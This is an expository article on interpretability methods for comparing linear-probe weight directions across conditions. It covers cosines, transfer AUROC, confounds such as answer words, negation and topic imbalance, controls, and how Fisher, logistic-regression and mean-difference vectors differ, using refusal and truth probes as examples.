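# Comparing probe weight directions across conditions to test for a shared decision direction

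## What a probe's weight vector is, and what a shared direction would mean

Comparing probe directions is a method in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside a trained neural network. A researcher picks a binary choice that a language model makes, such as refusing a request or answering it, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two outcomes apart from the model's internal values. The researcher then trains another probe in a different condition, such as a different persona, prompt format, or reason for refusing. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal values, and the angle between the two directions is evidence about whether the model represents the decision in the same way in both conditions. The angle is easy to compute but much harder to interpret, mostly because two representations can be the same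 in one sense and different in another.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token, and the next layer computes its own activations from these. In Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, each activation has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 50 tokens produces 50 activations at each layer, so a researcher must first choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because, in these models, only its activation can contain information from the whole prompt.

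A linear probe scores an activation $h$ by its dot product with a learned vector $w$, usually plus a constant:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b = w_1h_1 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Training, most often by logistic regression, adjusts $w$ and $b$ until activations from one outcome tend to score high and activations from the other tend to score low. The language model stays fixed. The probe's weight vector, $w$, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, so a step along $w$ raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction, and a step at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

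The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a refusal probe gives three refused prompts the scores 4, 3 and 1, and two answered prompts the scores 2 and 0. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a refused and an answered prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe's direction is reversed, so it almost always scores the negative example higher. The constant $b$ does not affect the AUROC, because adding the same number to every score does not change their order.

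### The cosine

The cosine of the angle between two weight vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}$$

If $w_A = (2, 1, 2)$ and $w_B = (1, 2, 2)$, their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length 3, so their cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27°. Doubling $w_B$ doesn't change the cosine. The vector $(2, -2, -1)$ is orthogonal to $w_A$ because their dot product is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0.

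Even with a cosine of 0.89, the probes can disagree. For the activation $(1, -1, 0)$, probe A returns 1 and probe B returns −1, so with $b = 0$ they put it in opposite classes. How often this happens depends on how often the model produces such activations, which the cosine doesn't measure.

Both vectors must come from the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) finds that most steering directions rotate from layer to layer, so much that vectors for the same concept at distant layers are nearly orthogonal. It therefore computes a cosine within each layer and then averages the cosines, since averaging the vectors first would erase the relationship between them.

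### Where the method comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed linear probes at the layers of image classifiers and likened them to thermometers, which take a reading without influencing the model. They were interested in how well each probe classified rather than in the direction of its weight vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the vector itself. Their "concept activation vector" is the normal to the boundary between activations of, for example, striped images and random ones, and they measured how much a small step along it changes the network's output for "zebra". They noted that related concepts such as brown hair and black hair yield vectors far from orthogonal. Because a random set of images also yields a vector, they typically repeated the training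 500 times and kept only concepts with consistent results. Neuroscientists have also compared coding directions across contexts. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys whose task switched between two contexts without warning. Their "parallelism score" averages the cosines between a variable's coding directions in different conditions, and they paired it with a test of whether a decoder works in conditions absent from its training. In one prefrontal area, just after a stimulus appeared, decoders trained on all conditions identified the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, while decoders tested on new conditions were at chance. Neuroscientists have continued to use both tools. *Activity Subspaces in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Distinguish States of the World* reports angles between decoder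 weight vectors from two phases of a task alongside cross-decoding, and *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses cross-condition decoding to test whether a variable keeps one format.

### The inference under test

Applied to a language model's decisions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Collect activations in condition A, label each by what the model did, train a probe and keep its weight vector $w_A$.
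2. Do the same in condition B, at the same layer and token position, and keep $w_B$.
3. Compute the cosine.
4. If it is high, conclude that the model uses one representation of the decision in both conditions. If it is low, conclude that it uses two.

Everything up to the cosine is measurement, but interpreting the cosine takes an inference that researchers often make quickly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe for the same behaviour and gives the standard interpretation that a cosine near 1 means the probes found the same direction up to scale, while values well below 1 mean "genuinely different directions".

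Papers differ in how far below 1 a cosine must be before they call two directions different. *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the directions that two prompt prefixes induce. It treats a cosine of −0.04 in a Llama model as evidence of distinct directions and 0.47 in a Gemma model as partial overlap. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) treats a higher cosine, 0.55 (an angle of roughly 57°), as evidence of two different directions. The choice of layer can matter as much as the cutoff. In the same paper, probes for one target fitted in two contexts have nearly the same direction in shallow layers but different directions in deep ones, in all four model families examined. The paper also warns that a cosine between coefficient vectors does not itself measure the effect it studies.

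### Three claims behind "shared direction"

A researcher who reports a shared direction may mean that activations that score high on one probe also score high on the other. This is a claim about the data as well as the probes. The direct evidence is transfer, measured by running probe A on the activations from condition B and computing the AUROC. The cosine between the weight vectors is only a rough substitute. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared ordinary cosines between truthfulness probes with their AUROC in each other's domains, and the cosine accounted for 56% of the variance.

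Alternatively, the claim may be that the decision moves activations alike. Here the object is the mean difference, the average activation under refusal minus the average under answering, and the claim is that it points the same way in both conditions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) works through a clean case with squares and circles in red and blue. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, define $u_{\text{blue}}$ likewise, and let $\alpha$ be their cosine. A probe that points along $u_{\text{red}}$ separates the blue averages by

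$$\frac{u_{\text{red}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|} \cdot u_{\text{blue}} = \alpha\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the red probe separates the blue shapes as well as it could. When $\alpha = 0$, it does not separate their averages, and when $\alpha < 0$, it ranks them in the wrong order. The cosine works well here only because the probe is the mean difference. Logistic regression can return a vector that points in a different direction from the mean difference, and then the cosine between weight vectors does not measure how the decision moves activations.

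The strongest claim is that later layers read the decision from the same direction in both conditions. No analysis of stored activations can settle this. A researcher has to change activations along the direction while the model runs, in both conditions, and see whether the decision changes. This test is needed because information that a probe can read may never reach the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models can encode causal direction while their yes/no outputs fail to express it, yet a probe in that paper still transfers well between datasets.

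Interventions are also ambiguous, because vectors with similar effects on behaviour can point in different directions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors for one setting by several methods and added them to three models' activations. Vectors found by optimisation were nearly orthogonal to those from mean differences (cosines within 0.04 of zero), yet they had comparable effects on behaviour.

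A toy model shows that two conditions can share a decision direction even when their mean differences have a low cosine. Activations have three coordinates, and in both conditions the later layers use only the first to determine whether the model refuses (1) or answers (0). In condition A, refusal also comes with a rise of 2 in the second coordinate, perhaps because the refused prompts share a topic. In condition B, it comes with a rise of 2 in the third. The mean differences between refused and answered prompts are $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 2)$, and their cosine is 1/5. A researcher relying on the cosine would report two representations, although the later layers use the single direction $(1, 0, 0)$ in both conditions.

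Transfer in this model depends on the noise level. If we use $(1, 2, 0)$ as the probe for A and run it in B, refused prompts score 1 higher on average than answered ones. If the second and third coordinates carry independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has noise with standard deviation $2\sigma$, and the AUROC is $\Phi(1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, the AUROC is 0.64 in B, compared with 0.96 in A. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is above 0.99 in B. The cosine between the mean differences is 0.2 at both noise levels.

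### Two published comparisons

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3-8B activations to separate machine-generated from human-written text. The label describes the text rather than a decision by the model, but the probes' weight vectors can be compared across conditions in the same way. The team used 16 datasets from four benchmarks, which vary in domain, language, generating model and writing task, with 1,500 training texts per dataset. At layer 16, where the probes transferred best, the weight vectors were highly similar within a benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks. They concluded that the probes recover a shared direction.

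The paper has good independent evidence that the probes read alike. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same benchmark reached average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.99, though these scores average over all layers while the cosines come from one. In paired datasets from one benchmark, the lines between the average human and average machine activation were also broadly parallel, with Reddit the clearest exception. This is some evidence that machine authorship shifts activations in a similar direction across datasets. The paper gives no evidence on whether later layers use the direction, and its limitations section leaves causality and universality to future work.

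In the other study, *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed six small models that take images as well as text. They rendered traffic scenes in a simulator so that the images in a set differed in only one respect: whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was present, how many there were, where an object was, or which way it faced. Each concept had two versions, and probes for the two versions mostly had more similar weights than probes for different concepts. The similarity was weakest for orientation, where the cosine between the pedestrian and bicycle versions reached only 0.20 in the best model.

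The orientation probes classified poorly, and the weight vector of a probe that has not learned its concept is not evidence about how the model represents that concept. The 0.20 therefore doesn't show that orientation has two separate representations. The result for InternVL3.5, one of the six models, is more informative because its presence probes worked well. The cosine between its pedestrian and barrel presence probes was much lower than in the other models. The paper's tentative explanation is that InternVL3.5 encodes which object is present more than the fact that something is present.

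They went further than most by adding the probe weights to activations during generation. A model that had described a person crossing the road then described an empty road, and a left blinker was described as a right one, but descriptions of orientation did not change. This is evidence that the models use the individual directions. A claim of one shared "presence" direction would also require testing whether the pedestrian vector removes a barrel from the description. The published examples do not test this, because they steer each image with the vector for the object it shows.

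## Defining the decision and matching the conditions

In the three-coordinate toy model, the cosine was low because refused prompts differed from answered ones in more than the decision. Differences in topic, phrasing or the word the model is about to produce can also make the cosine high if the conditions share them. Later analysis can't fully correct for these differences, so most of the work of a good comparison comes before training the probes.

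### What the label records

A label can record whether a prompt is harmful or whether the model refuses it. These are different variables, but in a well-behaved model they mostly coincide, so a probe for either will score well on both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the request's last token, and by whether the model refuses at the last of the template tokens that follow. In a task designed to distinguish the two, steering along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects. A high cosine between harmfulness probes from two personas therefore would not show whether the model refuses in the same way under both.

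The labels can be told apart only on prompts where they disagree, such as harmful requests that the model answers, and these can be scarce. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) tested lie detectors on role-play scenarios with and without an incentive to lie. Llama-3-8B mostly lied when it had the incentive, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting the incentive alone. Ruling this out required honest replies to scenarios with an incentive, and there were only six. Their detector classified these with an average accuracy of 82%, which is some evidence that it detects lying rather than the incentive, though they advise caution with so few cases.

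Correctness labels carry a similar risk, because the activations may track which answer the model favours rather than which is correct. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes on two sets of answer pairs labelled correct and wrong. The model gave more probability to the correct answer in the first set and to the wrong answer in the second. On the same held-out questions, probes from the first set beat a baseline that ranks answers by their average log-probability, and probes from the second fell below it, in all twelve comparisons. Steering vectors from the two kinds of data pointed in nearly opposite directions in a low-dimensional projection. If a model is mostly right in condition A and mostly wrong in condition B, probes trained on correctness labels could therefore have a strongly negative cosine even if the model represents its preferred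 answer identically in both.

Labels for a probe of the model's decisions should come from the model's behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) derives its labels from the model's choices between pairs of tasks. The first word of a reply may not show what the model decided. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares ways of reading models' judgments of stories in several languages. For negative questions, such as "Wasn't that wrong?", a fixed rule for interpreting yes and no gave results that correlated at only 0.73 with the yes/no answers to the plain question. The full sentences still expressed the same judgments, so the error came from the rule. The model may also refuse some prompts in one sample and answer them in the next. A researcher can sample several replies and keep only the prompts with a clear majority, but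 this leaves out the closest decisions.

### Layer and token position

Bürger and colleagues read activations at the final token of each statement, because earlier experiments that copied activations from one run into another had located truth information there. They chose layer 12 of Llama-3-8B because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to the spread within each class.

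A probe can measure different things at different token positions. At the last token of the prompt, Yu and colleagues could predict how concentrated the model's answers would be, meaning how often two samples would agree. At the last token of an answer, they could predict how probable that answer was under the model, relative to the alternatives. If one condition's probe came from before the answer and the other's from after it, the probes would differ even if the conditions were otherwise identical.

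Whether the conditions appear to share a direction also depends on the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the truth vectors for statements with and without added context are orthogonal in early layers and converge in the middle ones, the opposite order from *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Picking the layer with the highest cosine biases the result upward. It is safer to choose the layer by how well the probes classify held-out prompts within each condition before computing the cosine, or to report the cosine at every layer.

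Smaller implementation choices also affect a probe's score. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote 12 versions of a pipeline for probing whether a model is being tested, all consistent with the pipeline's published description. They differed in details such as which layers they used, which tokens they averaged and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the probe's score, more than any other single factor and over ten times the share accounted for by the choice of model.

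### Topic, balance and wording

Suppose that in both conditions 80% of the refused prompts and 20% of the answered ones concern medicine. Each mean difference then contains 0.6 times the vector $u$ that separates medical activations from the rest. Let the decision contribute a vector of length 2 in each condition, with the two orthogonal to each other, and let $0.6u$ have length 3 and be orthogonal to both. The cosine is

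$$\frac{3^2}{2^2 + 3^2} = \frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69$$

although the conditions share no decision direction. Keeping the same ratio of refused to answered prompts within every topic removes the topic term. If that would discard too much data, the researcher can compute a mean difference for each topic and average them.

After Bürger and colleagues removed the truth directions common to all topics, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it did not generalize to other topics. They inferred that some features correlate with truth within only one topic, so they included equally many statements from each topic.

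The overall balance between outcomes mainly affects how noisy the estimated direction is. With 100 refused and 100 answered prompts, and activations with variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction, the variance of the difference in means along that direction is $0.02\sigma^2$. With 190 and 10, it is $0.105\sigma^2$, over five times as large. Noise moves the cosine towards zero, so a condition in which the model almost never refuses can appear to have its own direction just because the estimate is noisy.

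Wording is harder to control, and Noël measured its effect. The study crossed six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and wrapped identical task text in each of the 36 pairs. For every pair, Noël took the mean difference between the two framings as the direction, in ten small open models. Directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Only about 27% of the variance in direction was common to all framings.

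In this design, the framing defines the two classes, so the direction includes the full effect of its wording. The result therefore matters most for studies that label prompts by type. A persona prompt placed before every item, whether the model refuses or answers it, is a milder problem because any constant shift it adds cancels when the class means are subtracted. However, the prompt's effect may vary between items. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes often changed their output when an irrelevant premise came before the statement.

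Using several framings in each condition makes the estimated direction depend less on any one of them. If the directions from any two framings had a cosine of 0.37, averaging six different framings in each condition would raise the expected cosine between the two conditions' averages to about 0.78. Repeating one framing over more items would not help, since a single item was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly in Noël's data.

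### The answer word

Many experiments ask the model to state its decision in one word, and that word is a confound even when the topics and prompts match perfectly. If the question is "Should the assistant refuse this request?", then "yes" means refusal. If it is "Should the assistant answer this request?", then "yes" means the opposite. A simple model of the activation is

$$h = d\,g + d\,m\,t + \text{noise}$$

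Here $d$ is the decision, +1 for refusing and −1 for answering. The mapping $m$ is +1 if "yes" means refusal and −1 if "yes" means answering, so the product $dm$ is +1 exactly when the model's word is "yes". The vectors $g$ and $t$, orthogonal to each other, are the effects of the decision and of the word. When a condition uses a single mapping, its mean difference is

$$(g + m\,t) - (-g - m\,t) = 2(g + m\,t)$$

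If both conditions use the mapping $m = 1$, both mean differences are $2(g + t)$ and their cosine is 1. The cosine is still 1 when $g = 0$, meaning that the activations contain nothing about the decision beyond the word that expresses it.

A similar problem arises whenever a researcher reads the activation at the answer token. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) forces a model to answer each question with "Yes" and then with "No", and subtracts the "No" activation at the answer token from the "Yes" activation. At the embedding layer, before any computation, this difference is the embedding of "Yes" minus the embedding of "No", so the differences for any two questions have a cosine of 1. Reading at the last prompt token doesn't solve the problem, because the model predicts its next word from that token's activation, which can contain $t$ before the word appears.

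Now suppose that each condition has its own decision vector, $g_A$ and $g_B$, orthogonal to each other and to $t$ and equal in length to each other. With the same mapping in both conditions,

$$\cos = \frac{(g_A + t)\cdot(g_B + t)}{\|g_A + t\|\,\|g_B + t\|} = \frac{\|t\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

where $\|g\|$ is the common length of the decision vectors. If $t$ is as long as they are, the cosine is 0.5. A researcher might report partial overlap, although the word is all that the two conditions share.

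The opposite error arises when the conditions share $g$ but reverse the mapping, perhaps because one prompt asks whether to refuse and the other whether to comply. The mean differences are then $2(g + t)$ and $2(g - t)$, and

$$\cos = \frac{\|g\|^2 - \|t\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|t\|^2}$$

The cosine is 0 when the vectors have equal length and 0.6 when $t$ is half as long as $g$. The same problem affects transfer. If we apply the probe $g + t$ from condition A to condition B, its average score is $d(\|g\|^2 - \|t\|^2)$. The probe is at chance when the vectors have equal length and ranks the decisions in the wrong order when $t$ is longer than $g$, even though the model represents the decision identically in both conditions.

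Counterbalancing removes the word term $t$. In each condition, the researcher computes a mean difference under each of the two mappings. The results are $2(g + t)$ and $2(g - t)$, which average to $2g$. Averaging also cancels any constant effect of the two question wordings.

Pooling all the prompts and taking one mean difference is less reliable, even with equal numbers of each mapping, because a model may be biased toward one word. Suppose it refuses 50% of prompts when "yes" means refusal and 10% when "no" does. The average of $m$ is then 2/3 among its refusals and −2/7 among its answers. The pooled mean difference is $2g + (2/3 - 2/7)\,t$, or about $2g + 0.38t$, so about a fifth of the original word term remains.

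| Decision vectors in A and B | Mapping | $t$ half as long as $g$ | Equal length | $t$ twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal | Same in both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Same | Reversed in B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Orthogonal | Reversed in B | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Same | Counterbalanced | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal | Counterbalanced | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option letters need the same treatment. *BayesBench* (2026) asks each two-option question twice with the letters swapped and averages the probabilities. Yu and colleagues put each answer in each position equally often, which cancels the effect of position if position adds the same amount for every answer. These procedures correct the model's measured preference, and therefore the label. To correct the direction too, a researcher must also average the activations over the mappings of letters to answers.

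Free-form refusals are harder to handle because they often begin with the same few words in every condition. One remedy is to have the model state its decision in arbitrary code words, and to swap their meanings across prompts. But this changes the task, so the resulting direction may not be the one behind ordinary refusals.

### Truth and negation

The same algebra explains a long-running puzzle about truth probes. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate true from false statements and found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues collected affirmative statements on six topics and negated each by inserting "not". For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and its negation is true. They then modelled the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

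$$\hat a = \mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average activation, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and the polarity $p$ is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. Apart from the topic average, this is the answer-word model with truth in place of the decision and polarity in place of the mapping. The product $\tau p$ has a plain meaning as well. It is +1 whenever the two items in the sentence belong together (Bhopal and India, say), whether or not the sentence contains "not". In affirmative statements, truth and belonging together are the same thing, so no probe trained on them alone can tell $t_G$ from $t_P$.

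Both vectors were estimated by least squares and tested on topics left out of the fit. The general direction $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both polarities, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the pooled data. The direction $t_P$ had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, so it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learned a mixture of the two vectors and did not separate true negated statements from false ones. Adding negated statements to the training data, a form of counterbalancing, restored generalisation. The two-dimensional pattern also appeared in Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and two Gemma models.

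The polarity term isn't always present. Statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, apparently because the model does not represent "larger" and "smaller" as affirmation and negation. The size of the polarity term also depends on depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the share of truth-related variance that each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1, but by the middle layers the general direction explained more. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of two orthogonal vectors, the formula for a reversed mapping gives a cosine of about −0.6 between affirmative and negated truth probes at layer 7, and a positive cosine by the middle layers.

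*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. This fits the algebra, in which the relative lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$, both properties of the model, determine the result.

### Controls

A text baseline measures how well the wording alone predicts the label. The researcher trains the same classifier on word counts, or on the output of a separate text encoder, and compares its performance with the probe's. Noël found that word counts alone separated the standard test-awareness prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, and did equally well on a widely used set of harmful and harmless instructions. On such data, a high probe score is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the text. Gilg and colleagues trained a text-encoder baseline for this reason. The baseline's transfer score between conditions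 is also worth reporting, because a probe that transfers no better than a text classifier may be relying on wording common to both conditions. Cosines from the encoder are less useful because its vectors are in a different space.

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis shows what scores the procedure produces when the labels carry no information. In Noël's reanalysis, directions from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of the scores published for four models when the best score over all layers was used. The shuffle should preserve the structure of the data. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps labels within pairs, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* also keeps each question and its reversed version in the same cross-validation fold, so that neither helps the probe classify the other. Shuffling cannot reveal an answer-word confound, because it breaks the label's link to the word as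 well as its link to the decision.

Comparing probes on matched prompts where the decision doesn't arise can reveal similarity that comes from the experimental design. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probes for six moral foundations (broad kinds of moral concern) in the small model OLMo-2 1B and found an average cosine of 0.26 at layer 7. Probes for six non-moral concepts, trained on pairs matched the same way, had cosines near zero, although each reached perfect accuracy at its best layer. The pairing procedure therefore doesn't explain the moral probes' similarity.

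The paper also finds that contrasting every concept with the same pool of neutral text inflates the cosines. If the two concept averages, $a$ and $b$, and the pool average, $n$, are orthogonal and equally long, the differences $a - n$ and $b - n$ have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain $-n$. A study of refusal under two conditions should therefore give each condition its own answered prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with minimally edited versions of each refused prompt.

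The most direct control for the answer word is a prompt that tells the model which word to say. The model still produces "yes" or "no" but has nothing to decide, so the difference between the mean activations for the two words estimates $t$. If this estimate has a high cosine with the supposed decision direction, the probe is mostly detecting the word.

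## Choosing which vector to compare

A researcher can compute several vectors from the same labelled activations, and each could reasonably be called the decision direction. The angles between them can be large even within one condition. The choice of vector can determine whether two conditions appear to share a direction. One kind of vector may have a cosine of 1 between the conditions while another, computed from the same data, has a cosine of 0.22.

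### Four candidates

With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the average activations under the two decisions, the mean difference is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

It needs no training, and it takes no account of how activations vary among inputs that lead to the same decision. The Fisher discriminant does. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance, a matrix that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates among inputs with the same decision. The Fisher vector is

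$$w_F = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$$

Of all directions, this one gives the largest gap between the two average scores relative to the spread of scores within each class.

Logistic regression has no such formula. An optimiser searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for one decision and −1 for the other, and the last term penalises long weight vectors. In one important case the result is the Fisher direction. Suppose that the activations for each decision follow a normal distribution and that the two distributions have the same covariance. Up to a constant, the log-odds of the decision given $h$ are then

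$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_0)-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_1)$$

The quadratic terms in $h$ cancel, leaving $(\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta)\cdot h$ plus a constant. With enough data and a weak penalty, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (Mauri, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) uses the same identity to turn a map of how brain scans change with age into weights that predict age from a scan.

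The activation pattern starts from a trained probe, whichever method produced it:

$$a = \Sigma w$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the activations in the condition, regardless of the decision. Each coordinate of $a$ is the covariance between that coordinate of the activation and the probe's score. Some versions of the formula also divide by the variance of the scores, which rescales the vector without changing any cosine.

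### Weights that cancel noise

The activation pattern comes from neuroscience. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) distinguished a good decoder from a good map of brain activity. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, while someone building a device for a paralysed patient needs accurate predictions. The best predictor may put large weights on signals that have nothing to do with the function.

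*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain connectivity, gives a minimal example. One measurement equals the target minus some noise, and the other equals the noise alone. Their sum is exactly the target, so the best predictor weights them equally, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the target. The activation pattern corrects this. It is zero for the second measurement because the score equals the target, which has zero covariance with the noise.

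The same thing can happen in a language model. Suppose one coordinate rises both when the model refuses and when the prompt is longer, and another tracks only length. A probe can classify better by subtracting some of the second coordinate from the first. Its weight vector then has a large component along length, even if refused and answered prompts have the same average length and the mean difference has no length component. Matching the prompts, as in the previous section, doesn't prevent this, because the probe uses variation within each class.

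*Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* says that decoder weights can be compared quantitatively between experimental conditions, but advises against interpreting them physiologically. It recommends transforming the decoder before interpreting it that way, and advises against using the transformed vector for prediction.

For the Fisher vector, the transformation recovers the mean difference exactly. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with the first decision. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes:

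$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Multiplying by $w_F = \Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ gives

$$\Sigma w_F = \delta + p(1-p)\,\delta\,(\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta) = \left[1+p(1-p)\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta\right]\delta$$

The bracket is a positive number, so the pattern points along $\delta$. The vectors $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ therefore also have the same direction, and a researcher who mistakenly uses the total covariance in Fisher's formula gets the same cosines.

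### A two-dimensional example

Take two conditions in which the decision moves activations identically. The mean difference is $(1, 0)$ in both, and each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The only difference is that the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of +0.8 in condition A and −0.8 in condition B. The Fisher vectors are

$$w_A \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_B\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

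and their cosine is

$$\frac{1-0.64}{1+0.64}\approx 0.22$$

In A, noise usually moves the two coordinates in the same direction, so subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes much of it. In B, noise moves them in opposite directions, so the probe has to add the second coordinate instead. The Fisher probe has an AUROC of 0.88 in A, compared with 0.76 for a probe along the mean difference. But when we apply A's Fisher probe to B, it amplifies the noise and its AUROC falls to 0.66, while the mean-difference probe still has 0.76. A researcher who compared only the Fisher vectors might report two decision directions even though the decision has the same effect on activations in A and B.

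The opposite can happen with the same two covariances. Let the mean difference be $(1, 0.8)$ in A and $(1, -0.8)$ in B. These vectors have a cosine of 0.22, so the decision moves activations in directions about 77° apart. But the Fisher vector is $(1, 0)$ in both conditions, so the cosine between the probes is 1, and each probe works as well in the other condition as in its own. In A, the second coordinate rises by 0.8 with the decision, but the noise correlation alone would predict that rise from the rise in the first coordinate. The second coordinate adds no information, so the best probe gives it zero weight.

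The weights and the mean difference can point in different directions even when the noise is uncorrelated. Suppose two coordinates are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the decision shifts each by one standard deviation. The mean difference is $(1, 10)$ and the Fisher vector is $(1, 0.1)$. Their cosine is 0.20, although both coordinates are equally informative.

### How far the vectors diverge in language models

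In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured the gap in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model reasoned step by step through questions from 25 tasks. The researchers then copied activations from this reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. These labels describe an activation's effect rather than a decision, but the vectors can be compared in the same way. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe for every task at three layers of both models, for a total of 150 probes. At the middle layer, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

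The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73° and 77°. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 for both models. So, as in the two-dimensional example, the weights of ordinary probes that classify well can be closer to perpendicular than parallel to the direction in which the classes differ.

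The weight vector was also less stable. Each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and the two least similar versions were compared. The median cosine between their weight vectors was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. It was 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference. Any two versions share three quarters of their training questions, which inflates the cosines for the weight vector.

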